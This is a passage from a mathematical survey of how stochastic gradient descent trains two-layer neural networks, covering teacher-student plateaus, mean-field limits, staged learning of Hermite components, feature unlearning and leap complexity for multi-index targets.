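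The condition on the start is necessary. Suppose every input coordinate is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and θ lies along the first coordinate axis. In phase retrieval, the learner's output is then the same for every input, but with Gaussian inputs it varies. Gheissari and Jagannath prove that such starts can lead to a different limiting equation. They also show that the fluctuations near a fixed point can depend on more than the mean and variance of the inputs, even when the weights are spread out. A calculation with Gaussian inputs may therefore correctly predict the large-scale path but not how a run leaves a plateau.

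### Teacher and student networks

Physicists knew the correction term long before these theorems. *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Saad and Solla, 1995) studies a student network that learns from the outputs of a fixed teacher network. The student's output is the sum of K neurons g(θᵢ·x), and the teacher's is the sum of M neurons g(θₙ\*·x), where g is the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve. SGD trains only the vectors θᵢ.

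Write aᵢ = θᵢ·x and bₙ = θₙ\*·x. For Gaussian inputs, the population loss depends only on the inner products Rᵢₙ = θᵢ·θₙ\* and Qᵢₖ = θᵢ·θₖ, together with those among the teacher's vectors, which stay fixed. With η = c/d and δᵢ = g′(aᵢ) times the difference between the teacher's and the student's output, the equations in flow time are

dRᵢₙ/dt = E[δᵢbₙ],

dQᵢₖ/dt = E[δᵢaₖ + δₖaᵢ] + c·E[δᵢδₖ].

The last term is the correction. As before, it changes the equations for the lengths and mutual overlaps of the student's vectors, but not the equation for their overlaps with the teacher.

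Saad and Solla solved these equations for three student neurons and three perpendicular teacher vectors of length one, and found a long plateau in the loss. For small c, all student vectors on the plateau equal the same multiple of the sum of the teacher's vectors. Their squared length is 0.2, and each has an overlap of 0.26 with every teacher vector. The population loss is 0.0203, compared with 0.5 for a student that always outputs zero. The loss has fallen 96% from its initial value, even though the three student neurons all compute the same function.

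The plateau is an unstable fixed point. If one student neuron has a slightly larger overlap with one teacher neuron than with the others, the difference grows exponentially. Each student neuron then comes to match a different teacher neuron, which is called specialisation. The difference grows by a factor of e in a flow time of about 2πK for large K, and 21.7 for K = 3. For K = 3 in dimension 10,000, starting from differences of order 1/√d, specialisation takes a flow time of about 100, or about 10 million samples with c = 0.1.

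Under the flow, the number of samples spent on the plateau is proportional to 1/c, which agrees with the solutions of the full equations. The full equations also include an effect absent from the flow, in which gradient noise gives each student vector a random component perpendicular to all teacher vectors. For K = 3, this raises the loss on the plateau by about 0.81Δ, where Δ is the squared length of the component. Larger steps therefore shorten the plateau but raise its loss. After specialisation, the loss falls exponentially to zero if c is below about √3π/K, and above this limit the perfect solution is unstable.

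### From a heuristic to a theorem

Saad and Solla derived their equations heuristically. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, proved them for Gaussian inputs, a fixed number of neurons and bounded activation functions with bounded first and second derivatives. Over Td samples, the expected gap between the statistics of SGD and the solution of the equations is at most C(T)/√d at every step. C(T) can grow with T, so the theorem alone doesn't cover a plateau whose length increases with d. In an experiment with 784 inputs and four teacher neurons, a single run of SGD closely matched the predicted loss, including the plateau and the drop after it.

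Goldt and colleagues then used the equations to study students with more neurons than the teacher. If the labels have noise of variance σ² and SGD trains only the first layer, the final population loss (leaving out the label noise) is, for small c,

(σ²c/2π)(K − M + M/√3).

With M = 2 teacher neurons, increasing the number of student neurons K from 2 to 5 makes the final loss 3.6 times larger. The three surplus neurons have no teacher neuron to match, so they only add error from the label noise. Without the correction, the final loss would be zero for both sizes, so the flow cannot explain why the larger student does worse. When SGD trained both layers of networks with error-function activations, however, the final loss stayed constant or fell as K grew.

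SGD can reach a poor classifier even when gradient noise is not the cause. Ben Arous and colleagues trained a network with two hidden neurons, described by seven statistics, to distinguish two Gaussian clusters, a task that one neuron can solve. They prove that, in the limit of very tight clusters, SGD first converges to a poor classifier with probability one half. The correction for gradient noise is proportional to the variance within the clusters and vanishes in this limit, so the flow has the same problem. For a Gaussian version of the XOR problem, which one neuron cannot solve, the probability of a poor result is 29/32 for a small network and tends to zero as the hidden layer gets wider.

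### The phase diagram of width and step size

Veiga, Stephan and colleagues (2022), in *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks*, let both the step size and the width vary with the dimension. Their student averages the outputs of p neurons instead of adding them. With η = c/d, where c may now depend on d, the drift of the overlaps per step is of order c/(pd) and the correction is of order c²/(p²d). The outcome therefore depends on how the ratio of the two, c/p, changes with d:

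| Ratio c/p as d grows | Behaviour of SGD |
|---|---|
| tends to zero | follows the flow and can learn the teacher perfectly, with order dp/c samples |
| stays constant | the correction remains, and label noise leaves a noise floor |
| grows more slowly than √d | noise dominates, and the overlaps with the teacher keep their initial values |
| grows faster than √d | the theorem gives no deterministic limit |

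Veiga and colleagues used eight student and four teacher neurons to test the case where the ratio tends to zero. When they reduced c in proportion to 1/√d, theory predicted that the final loss would also fall as 1/√d, and the fitted exponents were between −0.46 and −0.50. When they reduced c as d^(−1/4), the exponents were between −0.20 and −0.30. The predicted learning times assume that the student starts with some overlap with the teacher. If the student's vectors start uncorrelated with the teacher's, the solution of the limiting equations never leaves the plateau. How the specialisation time of these networks depends on a random start was still an open question in 2022.

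Part of the plateau reflects a lack of data rather than a weakness of SGD. Veiga and colleagues note that with few samples, even the best possible estimate of the teacher is unspecialised. Equilibrium calculations, which describe typical networks that fit a given data set but do not track their training, show that specialisation appears as the amount of data grows. According to *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025), this change is continuous for ReLU neurons and abrupt for error-function neurons. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) also finds a continuous change for ReLU.

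### Width proportional to dimension

Increasing the width at constant c reduces c/p, so wide networks can follow the flow at step sizes where narrow ones do not. But the number of overlaps grows with the square of the width, so the equations of Saad and Solla become impractical for wide networks.

Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, study the case where teacher and student have equal width k, proportional to the dimension, and the step size is small enough for the noise to vanish. They follow the distribution of all the overlaps rather than each overlap separately. Early in training, two summary statistics are enough, assuming that the overlaps are jointly Gaussian. In this stage, the student learns the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function while every overlap between individual neurons remains of order 1/√d,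 so the network can improve considerably before any student neuron resembles a teacher neuron.

Specialisation depends on the activation function's Hermite terms of degree above two. Let r now be the smallest such degree with a non-zero coefficient. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a fixed fraction of the neurons specialises after order kʳ/(log k)^(r−2) samples. For r = 3 this is k³/log k, although the network has only order k² parameters. Specialisation is faster by a constant factor if the network learns the linear and quadratic parts first, because they then no longer add to the gradient noise. Once specialisation begins, the Gaussian assumption fails, and Zhou and colleagues find no small closed set of statistics to replace it.

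## A wide two-layer network that learns a function in stages

Another way to describe a wide network is to track the distribution of weights across its neurons. In the limit of infinitely many neurons, gradient flow becomes a differential equation for this distribution. For single-index targets, the equation suggests that a network learns the constant, linear, quadratic and higher-degree parts of the function one after another.

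### The mean-field limit

Suppose a network averages the outputs of N neurons,

f(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢσ(θᵢ·x),

where σ now denotes the activation function and aᵢ is the output weight of neuron i. Reordering the neurons doesn't change f, so the population loss depends only on the distribution ρ of the pairs (aᵢ, θᵢ):

L(ρ) = E[(y − ∫ aσ(θ·x) ρ(da, dθ))²].

L is convex in the distribution ρ because the integral is linear in ρ and the square is convex, but it isn't convex in the weights of a finite network. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) showed that under mild conditions the smallest loss N neurons can reach is within order 1/N of the smallest loss over all distributions.

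The gradient for each neuron contains a factor 1/N, which one cancels by multiplying the step size by N. Under the flow, a neuron with weights w = (a, θ) then moves with velocity −∇Ψ(w; ρ), where, up to a constant factor,

Ψ(w; ρ) = −E[(y − f(x))·aσ(θ·x)]

is the rate at which the loss would change if one added neurons with weights w. The neurons influence each other only through f. Their distribution evolves according to

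∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ),

which is the equation for a fluid whose particles move with that velocity. Mathematicians call this a Wasserstein gradient flow, because it is the steepest descent of L when one measures the distance between two distributions by how far the neurons have to travel. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, derived the same limit for more general losses. They cite independent work from the same year by Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden and by Sirignano and Spiliopoulos.

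Although L is convex in ρ, the flow can get stuck because neurons have to move continuously. If the neurons occupy two regions with a barrier between them, the fraction in each region can't change, even if the best distribution has a different split. Mei and colleagues give an example in which the task is to tell apart two Gaussian distributions with the same mean and different variances. They trained 800 neurons with a non-monotone activation function in dimension 320. They started SGD from weight vectors of length about 0.1 and about 0.4, and one final loss was low and the other high. The mean-field equation predicted both outcomes, including the one where SGD failed.

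Mei and colleagues prove that, with a suitable increasing activation function, SGD comes close to the best possible loss on this task if d is large enough and N is at least a constant times d. SGD then uses on the order of d samples, regardless of N.

### What the convergence theorems assume

Chizat and Bach explain when the flow can avoid bad stationary points. At a stationary distribution, ∇Ψ is zero wherever there are neurons. At a global minimum, Ψ must also be zero at those neurons and nonnegative everywhere else. A bad stationary distribution can therefore have no neurons in directions where adding them would reduce the loss.

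The theorem rules this out under two main conditions. The first is homogeneity. For a ReLU neuron, multiplying both a and θ by r multiplies the output by r², so Ψ(rw) = r²Ψ(w). If Ψ is negative in some direction, a neuron pointing that way grows exponentially, and the distribution leaves the stationary point. The second is that the initial neurons cover all directions, for example by starting uniformly on a sphere. Chizat and Bach prove that the flow preserves a topological version of this property, so some neurons always point in the useful directions. They conclude that if the flow converges, it converges to a global minimum.

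The theorem assumes that the flow converges and requires a technical regularity condition that is hard to check. The ReLU result applies to a modified parameterisation, because the usual one has discontinuous gradients. The theorem gives no convergence rate, because it contains no lower bound on the fraction of neurons in the useful directions or on how fast those neurons grow. This fraction can be tiny in high dimension. For d = 100, only about one random direction in twenty million has an overlap above 0.5 with a given θ\*. At initialisation, the limiting distribution includes such neurons, but a network with a thousand neurons almost certainly has none.

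In low dimension, a few extra neurons can be enough for training to succeed. Chizat and Bach trained networks with two-dimensional weight vectors to fit the outputs of a four-neuron ReLU network. Training failed with 5 neurons but succeeded with 10 and with 100.

When Gaussian noise is added to every SGD step and large weights are penalised, Mei and colleagues can prove convergence instead of assuming it. Under smoothness conditions, SGD nearly reaches the minimum of the penalised loss in a time T that doesn't depend on N. Judging by their proof, T can be exponential in D, the number of parameters per neuron. The theorem also requires a width of at least a constant times D·exp(CT), which is doubly exponential in D if T is exponential in D. They have no general convergence theorem for SGD without added noise.

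### The kernel regime

These results depend on the factor 1/N in front of the sum. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, point out that standard initialisations give output coefficients of order 1/√N instead. With these coefficients, if every θᵢ moves a distance δ in the direction that helps, the output changes by order N·δ/√N = √N·δ, so a distance of order 1/√N is enough to change the output by a constant amount. With coefficients of order 1/N, the output changes only by order δ, so neurons have to move a distance of order one.

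In a very wide network with coefficients of order 1/√N, the features σ(θᵢ·x) hardly change during training. The network then behaves like a linear model on fixed random features, which is a kernel method. In this kernel or lazy regime, training is convex and so easier to analyse, but the network can't adapt its features to the hidden direction.

Fitting the degree-l part of a single-index target in the kernel regime therefore takes many more than dˡ samples and d^(l−1) neurons. For d = 1,000 and l = 3, these thresholds are a billion samples and a million neurons. A kernel method also learns low degrees before high ones, but its stages are separated by powers of the dimension, because the eigenvalue that controls degree l shrinks as the dimension grows. In the stages that Berthier and colleagues describe for mean-field networks, the flow time of each stage doesn't depend on d.

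### How wide the network must be, and for how long

For bounded activation functions, Mei and colleagues bound the difference between the loss of online SGD and the loss of the mean-field flow up to time T by roughly

C·exp(CT)·√max(1/N, η)·√(D + log(N/η)).

For a fixed T, N much larger than D and η much smaller than 1/D are therefore enough, up to logarithms. The exponential factor matters when T grows with the dimension d. If T is of order log d, the factor is a power of d, so a width that is polynomial in d is enough. If T is a power of d, as for targets with information exponent above two, the bound requires exponentially many neurons.

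*Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) shows that a polynomial width is enough for some of these targets. "Propagation of chaos" means that neurons that start independent stay nearly independent when there are many of them. The proof compares each neuron in the finite network with one that starts from the same weights and follows the mean-field equation.

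The single-neuron overlap equation helps explain why the distance between the two grows slowly. If dm/dt = v(m), a small error δ obeys dδ/dt = v′(m)δ, so it stays proportional to the speed v. For g = h₄ and d = 10,000, the speed rises from 4 × 10⁻⁶ at m = 0.01 to 0.375 at m = 0.5, so an early error grows by a factor of about 94,000. Over the same stretch, which takes a flow time of 1,251, the factor exp(βT) with β = 1 would be about 10^543. The curvature near the plateau is small because the neuron moves slowly there, and Glasgow and colleagues use a general version of this fact.

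The proof must also bound how errors spread between neurons. An error in one neuron changes the network's output, which causes errors in the others. If one neuron's error grew by a large factor, passed to a second neuron just before the second left the plateau, then to a third, and so on, the total error could grow exponentially even though no single neuron amplified errors by more than a power of d. The proof rules this out by showing that most neurons point in nearly perpendicular directions until they approach θ\*, so they influence each other only weakly. Close to θ\*, the loss is locally convex and errors shrink.

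For single-index targets with information exponent k ≥ 4, the theorem covers the full time, of order d^((k−2)/2), that the flow needs to reach a given loss. The link function must be even, have non-negative Hermite coefficients, and also be the network's activation function. Without evenness, about half the neurons could stay stuck at negative overlaps. The theorem requires d^(13k) neurons and d^(11k) training samples, so for k = 4 and d = 10 it needs 10^52 neurons. It therefore shows that a polynomial width suffices under these conditions, but it is no guide to practical widths. The finite network in the theorem also follows gradient flow on a fixed training set, so online SGD would need a separate argument.

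Other researchers have removed the exponential dependence on time for mean-field flows with added noise. According to Glasgow and colleagues, however, the inequality those results rely on introduces an exponential factor into the convergence time instead.

### Reducing the network to two numbers per neuron

Berthier and colleagues study a simpler case, in which the flow time needed for learning does not depend on d. The target is g(θ\*·x) with Gaussian inputs, and the network is the average of N neurons aᵢσ(θᵢ·x) with unit vectors θᵢ. The output weights aᵢ start at random values of order one, and the vectors θᵢ start in random directions. The flow trains the output weights 1/ε times faster than the vectors, where ε is small.

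Let gₗ and σₗ be the Hermite coefficients of the target and the activation function, and let mᵢ = θᵢ·θ\*. The loss also depends on the inner products θᵢ·θⱼ, but in a wide, high-dimensional network these are close to mᵢmⱼ. The reason is that the parts of θᵢ and θⱼ perpendicular to θ\* are nearly independent random vectors, and such vectors are almost perpendicular to each other. With angle brackets for the average over neurons, the loss becomes

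L = ½ Σ rₗ², where rₗ = gₗ − σₗ⟨amˡ⟩.

Each rₗ is the part of degree l that the network has yet to learn. The flow for each neuron is

ε da/dt = Σ σₗmˡrₗ,

dm/dt = a(1 − m²) Σ lσₗm^(l−1)rₗ.

The dimension d affects only the initial overlaps, which are of order 1/√d and therefore zero in the limit. The overlaps can still grow from zero if σ₁g₁ is not zero, because dm/dt = aσ₁g₁ at m = 0 while the linear part is unlearned. This corresponds to the easy case, information exponent one, in the single-neuron analysis.

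### The constant and linear parts

At first all overlaps are nearly zero, and only the average output weight ⟨a⟩ affects the loss. ⟨a⟩ obeys ε d⟨a⟩/dt = σ₀r₀, so r₀ shrinks like exp(−σ₀²t/ε), and the network learns the constant part in a time of order ε. From then on, ⟨a⟩ stays near g₀/σ₀.

Individual output weights can still move away from this average. Let a′ and m′ be the deviations of one neuron's output weight and overlap from the averages over all neurons. While the overlaps are small and the linear part is unlearned,

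ε da′/dt = σ₁g₁m′ and dm′/dt = σ₁g₁a′.

Both deviations eventually grow like exp(κt/√ε), where κ = |σ₁g₁|, and m′ is about √ε times as large as a′. A neuron with a larger output weight gains overlap faster, and the larger overlap in turn increases its output weight. The growth depends on initial differences between the output weights, because a′ would stay at zero if the weights all started equal.

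The linear part is learned once ⟨am⟩ is of order one. Since am grows like √ε·exp(2κt/√ε), this happens at

t ≈ √ε·ln(1/ε)/(4κ),

within a window of order √ε. At that point a is of order ε^(−1/4) and m of order ε^(1/4).

### Higher degrees

Suppose now that the network has learned all parts below degree l ≥ 2. If the term of degree l drives further growth, then

ε da/dt ≈ σₗgₗmˡ and dm/dt ≈ lσₗgₗam^(l−1).

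Multiplying the first equation by la and the second by m makes the right-hand sides equal, so m² − lεa² stays constant. Once both variables have grown well beyond their initial sizes, this means that a is about m/√ε, up to a constant. The part of degree l is learned when amˡ reaches order one. Substituting a ≈ m/√ε gives m^(l+1) ≈ √ε, and hence

m ≈ ε^(1/(2(l+1))) and a ≈ ε^(−l/(2(l+1))).

For l = 1 these are the sizes at the end of the linear stage.

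The same balance determines how long each stage takes. When the stage for degree l begins, m is of order ε^(1/(2l)) and am^(l−1) is of order one, since the network has just learned the part of degree l − 1. The overlap therefore grows at a speed of order one and doubles in a time of about ε^(1/(2l)). Each further doubling is faster, because the speed is proportional to mˡ/√ε, so the whole stage also takes a time of order ε^(1/(2l)). Nearly all of the drop in the loss comes during the last few doublings, which take about m/(am^(l−1)) = m²/(amˡ). Since amˡ is then of order one, this is about m², or ε^(1/(l+1)).

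With ε = 10⁻⁸ and all constants set to one (apart from the factor ¼·ln(1/ε) in the linear stage), the stages are:

| Part learned | Flow time | Window | Overlap afterwards | Output weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| linear | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |
| degree 2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.046 | 460 |
| degree 3 | 0.046 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| degree 4 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.16 | 1,600 |

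After the stage for degree l, the loss stays near half the sum of gⱼ² over all j > l until the next stage. The plateaus get longer, but the stages move closer together on a logarithmic scale. In this example, the windows would be longer than the gaps between stages from about degree six on, so the loss would no longer fall in separate steps.

The neurons never come close to θ\*. Their overlap with it is only about 0.16 even after the network learns the fourth-degree component. The network can still learn the target because large output weights make up for the small overlap, so overlap alone is a poor measure of its progress.

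### What is proved, and when the order fails

Berthier and colleagues prove the reduction to two numbers per neuron. Up to flow time T, the losses of the full network and the reduced equations differ by at most (1/√d + 1/√N) times a factor exponential in T(1 + T)²/ε². They derive the constant and linear stages non-rigorously, using matched asymptotic expansions, a standard technique for joining approximate solutions valid at different times.

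The times for degree two and above are a conjecture, supported by a theorem about a simplified model. The model's activation function has a single Hermite term, of degree l, and its weights start at the sizes that the previous stage should have produced. The theorem confirms both exponents, 1/(2l) for the time and 1/(l+1) for the window, if enough neurons start with suitable signs.

The conserved quantity m² − lεa² explains the condition on the signs. A neuron's output weight and overlap both grow if σₗamˡ has the same sign as gₗ, and both shrink if it has the opposite sign. When they shrink and m² > lεa², the output weight reaches zero first, changes sign, and the neuron starts to contribute to learning. When they shrink and m² < lεa², the overlap reaches zero first, and the neuron contributes nothing to later stages. If this happens to every neuron, learning stops.

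The simplified model leaves out an interaction between the stages. After the quadratic stage in the example, a typical neuron has am ≈ 460 × 0.046 ≈ 21, but the average of σ₁am must still equal g₁, which is of order one, so the neurons' linear contributions must largely cancel. A model with only one Hermite term does not have this constraint. A proof of the full order would have to show that the neurons can maintain this cancellation and still have the right signs for the next stage.

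Berthier and colleagues simulated the reduced equations for ten ReLU neurons and the target h₀ − h₁ − ⅔h₂. The network learned the three parts in order, in clearly separate stages at ε = 10⁻⁶ and less clearly at ε = 10⁻³. The simulations stopped at degree two because higher degrees would need a much smaller ε and therefore too much computation. With few neurons, the network often failed to learn some parts of the target. Gradient descent on the full network followed the reduced equations fairly well with 10 neurons and much better with 50.

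Certain targets and activation functions break the order:

- If σₗ = 0, the network can never learn the part of degree l, and the loss stays at or above ½gₗ². ReLU is an example for l = 3, because it equals (t + |t|)/2 and its only odd part is t/2. With unit weight vectors and no biases, a ReLU network therefore can't learn a cubic term.
- If g₁ = 0, overlaps that start at zero stay there, and the network learns only the constant part. Berthier and colleagues prove this for targets whose constant and linear coefficients both vanish, and the reduced equations give the same result whenever g₁ = 0. In finite dimension, the escape time depends on d, as it does for a single neuron.
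- If gₗ = 0 at some intermediate degree, nothing makes the weights grow during that stage, so they may be too small for the next one. Berthier and colleagues support this with a heuristic calculation.

### From the flow to online SGD

Online SGD in this setting takes steps of size η for the vectors θᵢ and η/ε for the output weights, and rescales the θᵢ to unit length after each step. With high probability, its loss differs from that of the flow, at every step up to flow time T, by at most about

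√(η(d + log N)) · M·exp((1 + 1/ε)·MT(1 + T/ε)²),

where M depends on bounds for the target, the activation function and the initial weights. Berthier and colleagues then assume that the learning order holds up to degree L and that the higher parts contribute little to the loss. For fixed ε and a fixed target loss, online SGD then reaches that loss with a number of samples proportional to d + log N. In the kernel regime, by comparison, the number of samples grows as a power of d that increases with the degree.

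The constant of proportionality is exponential in (T/ε)³. For ε = 0.01, the quadratic stage comes at T ≈ 0.3, and with the other constants set to one, the exponential factor is about e^27,000. The theorem also requires d and N to be at least as large as the constant. It establishes that the sample size is linear in d, but we can't use it to estimate how many samples SGD needs in practice.

A stability argument gives a more useful lower limit on the number of samples. Updating the output weights on one sample changes the network's output on that sample by about (η/ε)·⟨σ²⟩ times the error. If this factor exceeds 2, each update overshoots by more than the original error, so η must be below 2ε/⟨σ²⟩. For ε = 10⁻⁸ and ⟨σ²⟩ = 1, reaching the degree-four part at flow time 0.1 takes at least 5 million samples, however small d is. The gradient for θᵢ is also proportional to aᵢ, so the gradient noise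 in the first layer grows with the output weights. A smaller ε separates the stages more cleanly but requires smaller SGD steps.

### When the learned alignment disappears

Under other conditions, the overlap with the hidden direction first grows and then shrinks back towards zero. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) call this feature unlearning in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, and analyse it for SGD with large batches of fresh samples. They credit Montanari and Urbani (2025) with first identifying it, in two-layer networks under gradient flow.

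They start every output weight at the same positive value, assume that the target and activation function have no constant term, and take σ₁g₁ > 0. Letting the dimension and batch size go to infinity together, and then the width, they find that all neurons share one overlap m and one output weight a. These obey

dm/dt = a(1 − m²) Σ lσₗm^(l−1)(gₗ − σₗamˡ),

da/dt = Σ σₗmˡ(gₗ − σₗamˡ).

These are the equations of Berthier and colleagues with ε = 1 and identical neurons. In numerical solutions, the overlap usually changes quickly while the output weight barely moves, and then both drift slowly along a curve on which dm/dt = 0. When ε is small, the output weights are the fast variables instead. Imai and colleagues prove the separation of time scales only for small overlaps and otherwise assume it.

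Identical neurons can't fit most targets because two numbers, a and m, have to make amˡ match all the coefficients gₗ/σₗ. Suppose σ₁ = σ₂ = 1, g₁ = 1 and g₂ = −1, with all other coefficients zero. Fitting the linear part requires am = 1, and fitting the quadratic part requires am² = −1, which is impossible if a is positive. With a positive a, the best fit comes from keeping am near 1 and shrinking am² toward zero, so m goes to zero and a to infinity.

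The flow does this. If a starts at 1 and changes slowly, m first rises to about 0.31. When a is large, am is close to 1 and the loss is about ½ + 1/a, so the flow gives da/dt ≈ 1/a². The output weight then grows like (3t)^(1/3) and the overlap shrinks like (3t)^(−1/3), to about 0.07 at t = 1,000 and 0.007 at t = 1,000,000. The loss falls throughout, from 1 towards ½, which is the loss of a network that has learned only the linear part. The network would fit this target perfectly with a = m = −1, but the flow doesn't get there when a starts positive.

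Imai and colleagues prove a general version of this result under their assumption about time scales. Let p ≥ 2 be the lowest degree at which gₗσₗ is not zero, and q ≥ 2 the lowest degree at which σₗ is not zero. If the initial output weight is above a threshold, unlearning occurs in two cases:

- If p + 1 < 2q and g_pσ_p < 0, the overlap shrinks as t^(−1/(p+1)).
- If p + 1 > 2q, the overlap shrinks as t^(−1/(2q)), whatever the sign of g_pσ_p.

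In the first case, the lowest nonlinear term of the network has the wrong sign, as in the example. In the second, the activation function has a low-degree term that the target lacks, and only reducing m can suppress it. With a smaller initial output weight, the network may instead settle at a non-zero overlap. Imai and colleagues also found trajectories that leave the slow curve, gain overlap quickly and then return to the curve, so the loss falls in steps.

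The staged learning of Berthier and colleagues therefore differs from unlearning in its initial output weights as well as in which layer learns faster. Their output weights start at different values, so neurons with positive and negative a can combine to give ⟨am⟩ = 1 and ⟨am²⟩ = −1. The overlaps stay small in both cases, but in theirs the output weights grow enough to keep amˡ at order one for each new degree, while during unlearning only am stays at order one.

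Unlearning need not contradict Chizat and Bach's theorem. They let the width go to infinity at a fixed dimension, so every possible overlap, including large negative ones, occurs among the neurons at the start. Imai and colleagues let the dimension go to infinity first, so every overlap starts at zero.

Their limit theorem covers any fixed flow time, so it doesn't show that SGD on a finite network follows the decay all the way. To test this, they trained networks of 500 and 1,000 neurons in dimension 10,000 for up to 10,000 steps, with a fresh batch of 10,000 samples at each step. As predicted, the alignment gradually fell and the output weights grew, with visible random fluctuations. The smaller network's run used up to 100 million samples but covered a flow time of only 20.

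## Targets with several hidden directions

When a target depends on several hidden directions, the directions a network has already learned can create a gradient towards the others. The flow then moves from saddle to saddle, and the time it spends near each one depends on how many new directions the network has to learn at once.

### How one direction leads to the next

Suppose that each of the d inputs is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two targets that depend on only three of the inputs:

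x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

Kernel methods need on the order of d³ samples for either target. For a neural network, the second target is much easier.

To see why, take one neuron aσ(w·x) early in training, while the network's output is still small. Under the flow, its weight on input i changes at a speed proportional to E[f\*(x)σ′(w·x)xᵢ], where f\* is the target. For x₁x₂x₃, expanding σ′ in the small weights and setting all constants to one gives

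dw₁/dt = w₂w₃, dw₂/dt = w₁w₃, dw₃/dt = w₁w₂.

Each weight can grow only when the other two are nonzero. If all three start at 0.01, a typical size for d = 10,000, they reach 0.5 at t = 98. A single direction with information exponent 3 has the same slow start.

For the second target, the leading terms are

dw₁/dt = 1, dw₂/dt = w₁, dw₃/dt = w₁w₂.

Even if the weights start at exactly zero, w₁ grows like t, w₂ like t²/2 and w₃ like t⁴/8. The weight on x₁ creates a gradient for the weight on x₂, and the two together create one for the weight on x₃. The time each weight takes to grow does not depend on d.

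The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ lies between the two. The network learns the linear term first, leaving x₁x₂x₃. With w₁ now of order one, the remaining equations are dw₂/dt = w₁w₃ and dw₃/dt = w₁w₂. Both speeds are zero at w₂ = w₃ = 0, although the loss there is still positive. This point is a saddle, because the loss falls if w₂ and w₃ grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. Weights that start near 1/√d grow exponentially and leave the saddle after time of order log d. Without the linear term, the escape would take time of order √d.

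If the easiest remaining term contains l inputs that the network has not yet learned, the weight on each grows at a rate proportional to the product of the weights on the other l − 1. The plateau therefore lasts about as long as the one for a single direction with information exponent l.

### Targets that need only order d samples

As d grows, the initial weights on the hidden inputs tend to zero. Abbe and colleagues study a two-layer mean-field network trained by SGD on order d fresh samples, with a flow time that stays bounded as d grows. They prove that SGD succeeds exactly when the flow can reach an arbitrarily small loss starting from zero weights on the hidden inputs.

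It must therefore be possible to order the target's terms so that each adds at most one new input. Abbe and colleagues call this the merged-staircase property. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has it because the linear terms can introduce every input before the product term. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ does not, because x₃ and x₄ appear only together. Without the property, at least one weight stays at zero forever, and the loss stays above a positive constant.

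The property is also nearly sufficient, in that order d samples are enough for almost every choice of the non-zero coefficients. The exceptions come from symmetry. In x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves the target unchanged, so the flow keeps w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄ in every neuron. The network then gives x₁x₃ and x₁x₄ the same coefficient, although only x₁x₃ occurs in the target. Its mean squared error therefore cannot fall below 1, a quarter of the target's mean square.

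The proof of sufficiency covers networks whose two layers are trained one after the other, with an unusual activation function that is a polynomial of degree 2^(8P) near zero, where P is the number of hidden inputs. For P = 3, the degree is about 17 million. For simple staircases like x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, any sufficiently smooth activation works if its value and first P derivatives at zero are all nonzero.

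The link to SGD is again a bound on the distance from the flow. With N neurons, batches of b samples and a small enough step size, the outputs of the two networks differ up to flow time T by at most

exp(CT⁷) · (√((P + log d)/d) + √(log N/N) + √(η(d + log N)/b))

in root mean square, with high probability. In an experiment with d = N = 100 and a four-step staircase, SGD stayed close to the flow until convergence and learned the terms in order of degree.

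### Leap complexity

When T grows with the dimension, the exponential factor makes this bound useless, and targets without the merged-staircase property need a different analysis. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) measures the difficulty of such targets by their leap complexity. For any ordering of the target's non-zero terms, each term has some number of inputs that no earlier term contains. The leap complexity is the largest of these numbers, minimized over all orderings. A target has the merged-staircase property when its leap complexity is 1.

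For Gaussian inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials, and each new input counts toward the leap as many times as the degree of its polynomial. The target hₖ(x₁) therefore has leap k, which is also its information exponent. Inputs the network has already learned add nothing to the leap, whatever their degree. For example, h₂(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + h₂(x₃) + h₃(x₁)h₈(x₃) has a term of degree 11 but only leap 2, because the network can learn x₁ and x₃ from the h₂ terms first.

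Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD on a fully connected network needs on the order of d^max(Leap−1, 1) samples, up to logarithms, for almost all coefficients. For binary inputs, this gives:

| Target | Leap | Conjectured samples |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | d |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d² |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁵ |

Adding an easier term can thus make a target much easier to learn. For d = 100, ignoring constants, adding x₁x₂x₃ to the product of six inputs reduces the samples needed from 10 billion to 10,000.

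They prove a narrower result. The inputs are Gaussian, the hidden directions are coordinate axes, and the target is a chain of products such as h₂(x₁) + h₂(x₁)h₃(x₂), in which every leap is at least 2. SGD trains the first layer before the second and limits the size of weights that have grown large. If D is the largest leap, neurons with suitable initial signs align with all the hidden inputs in about d^(D−1) steps.

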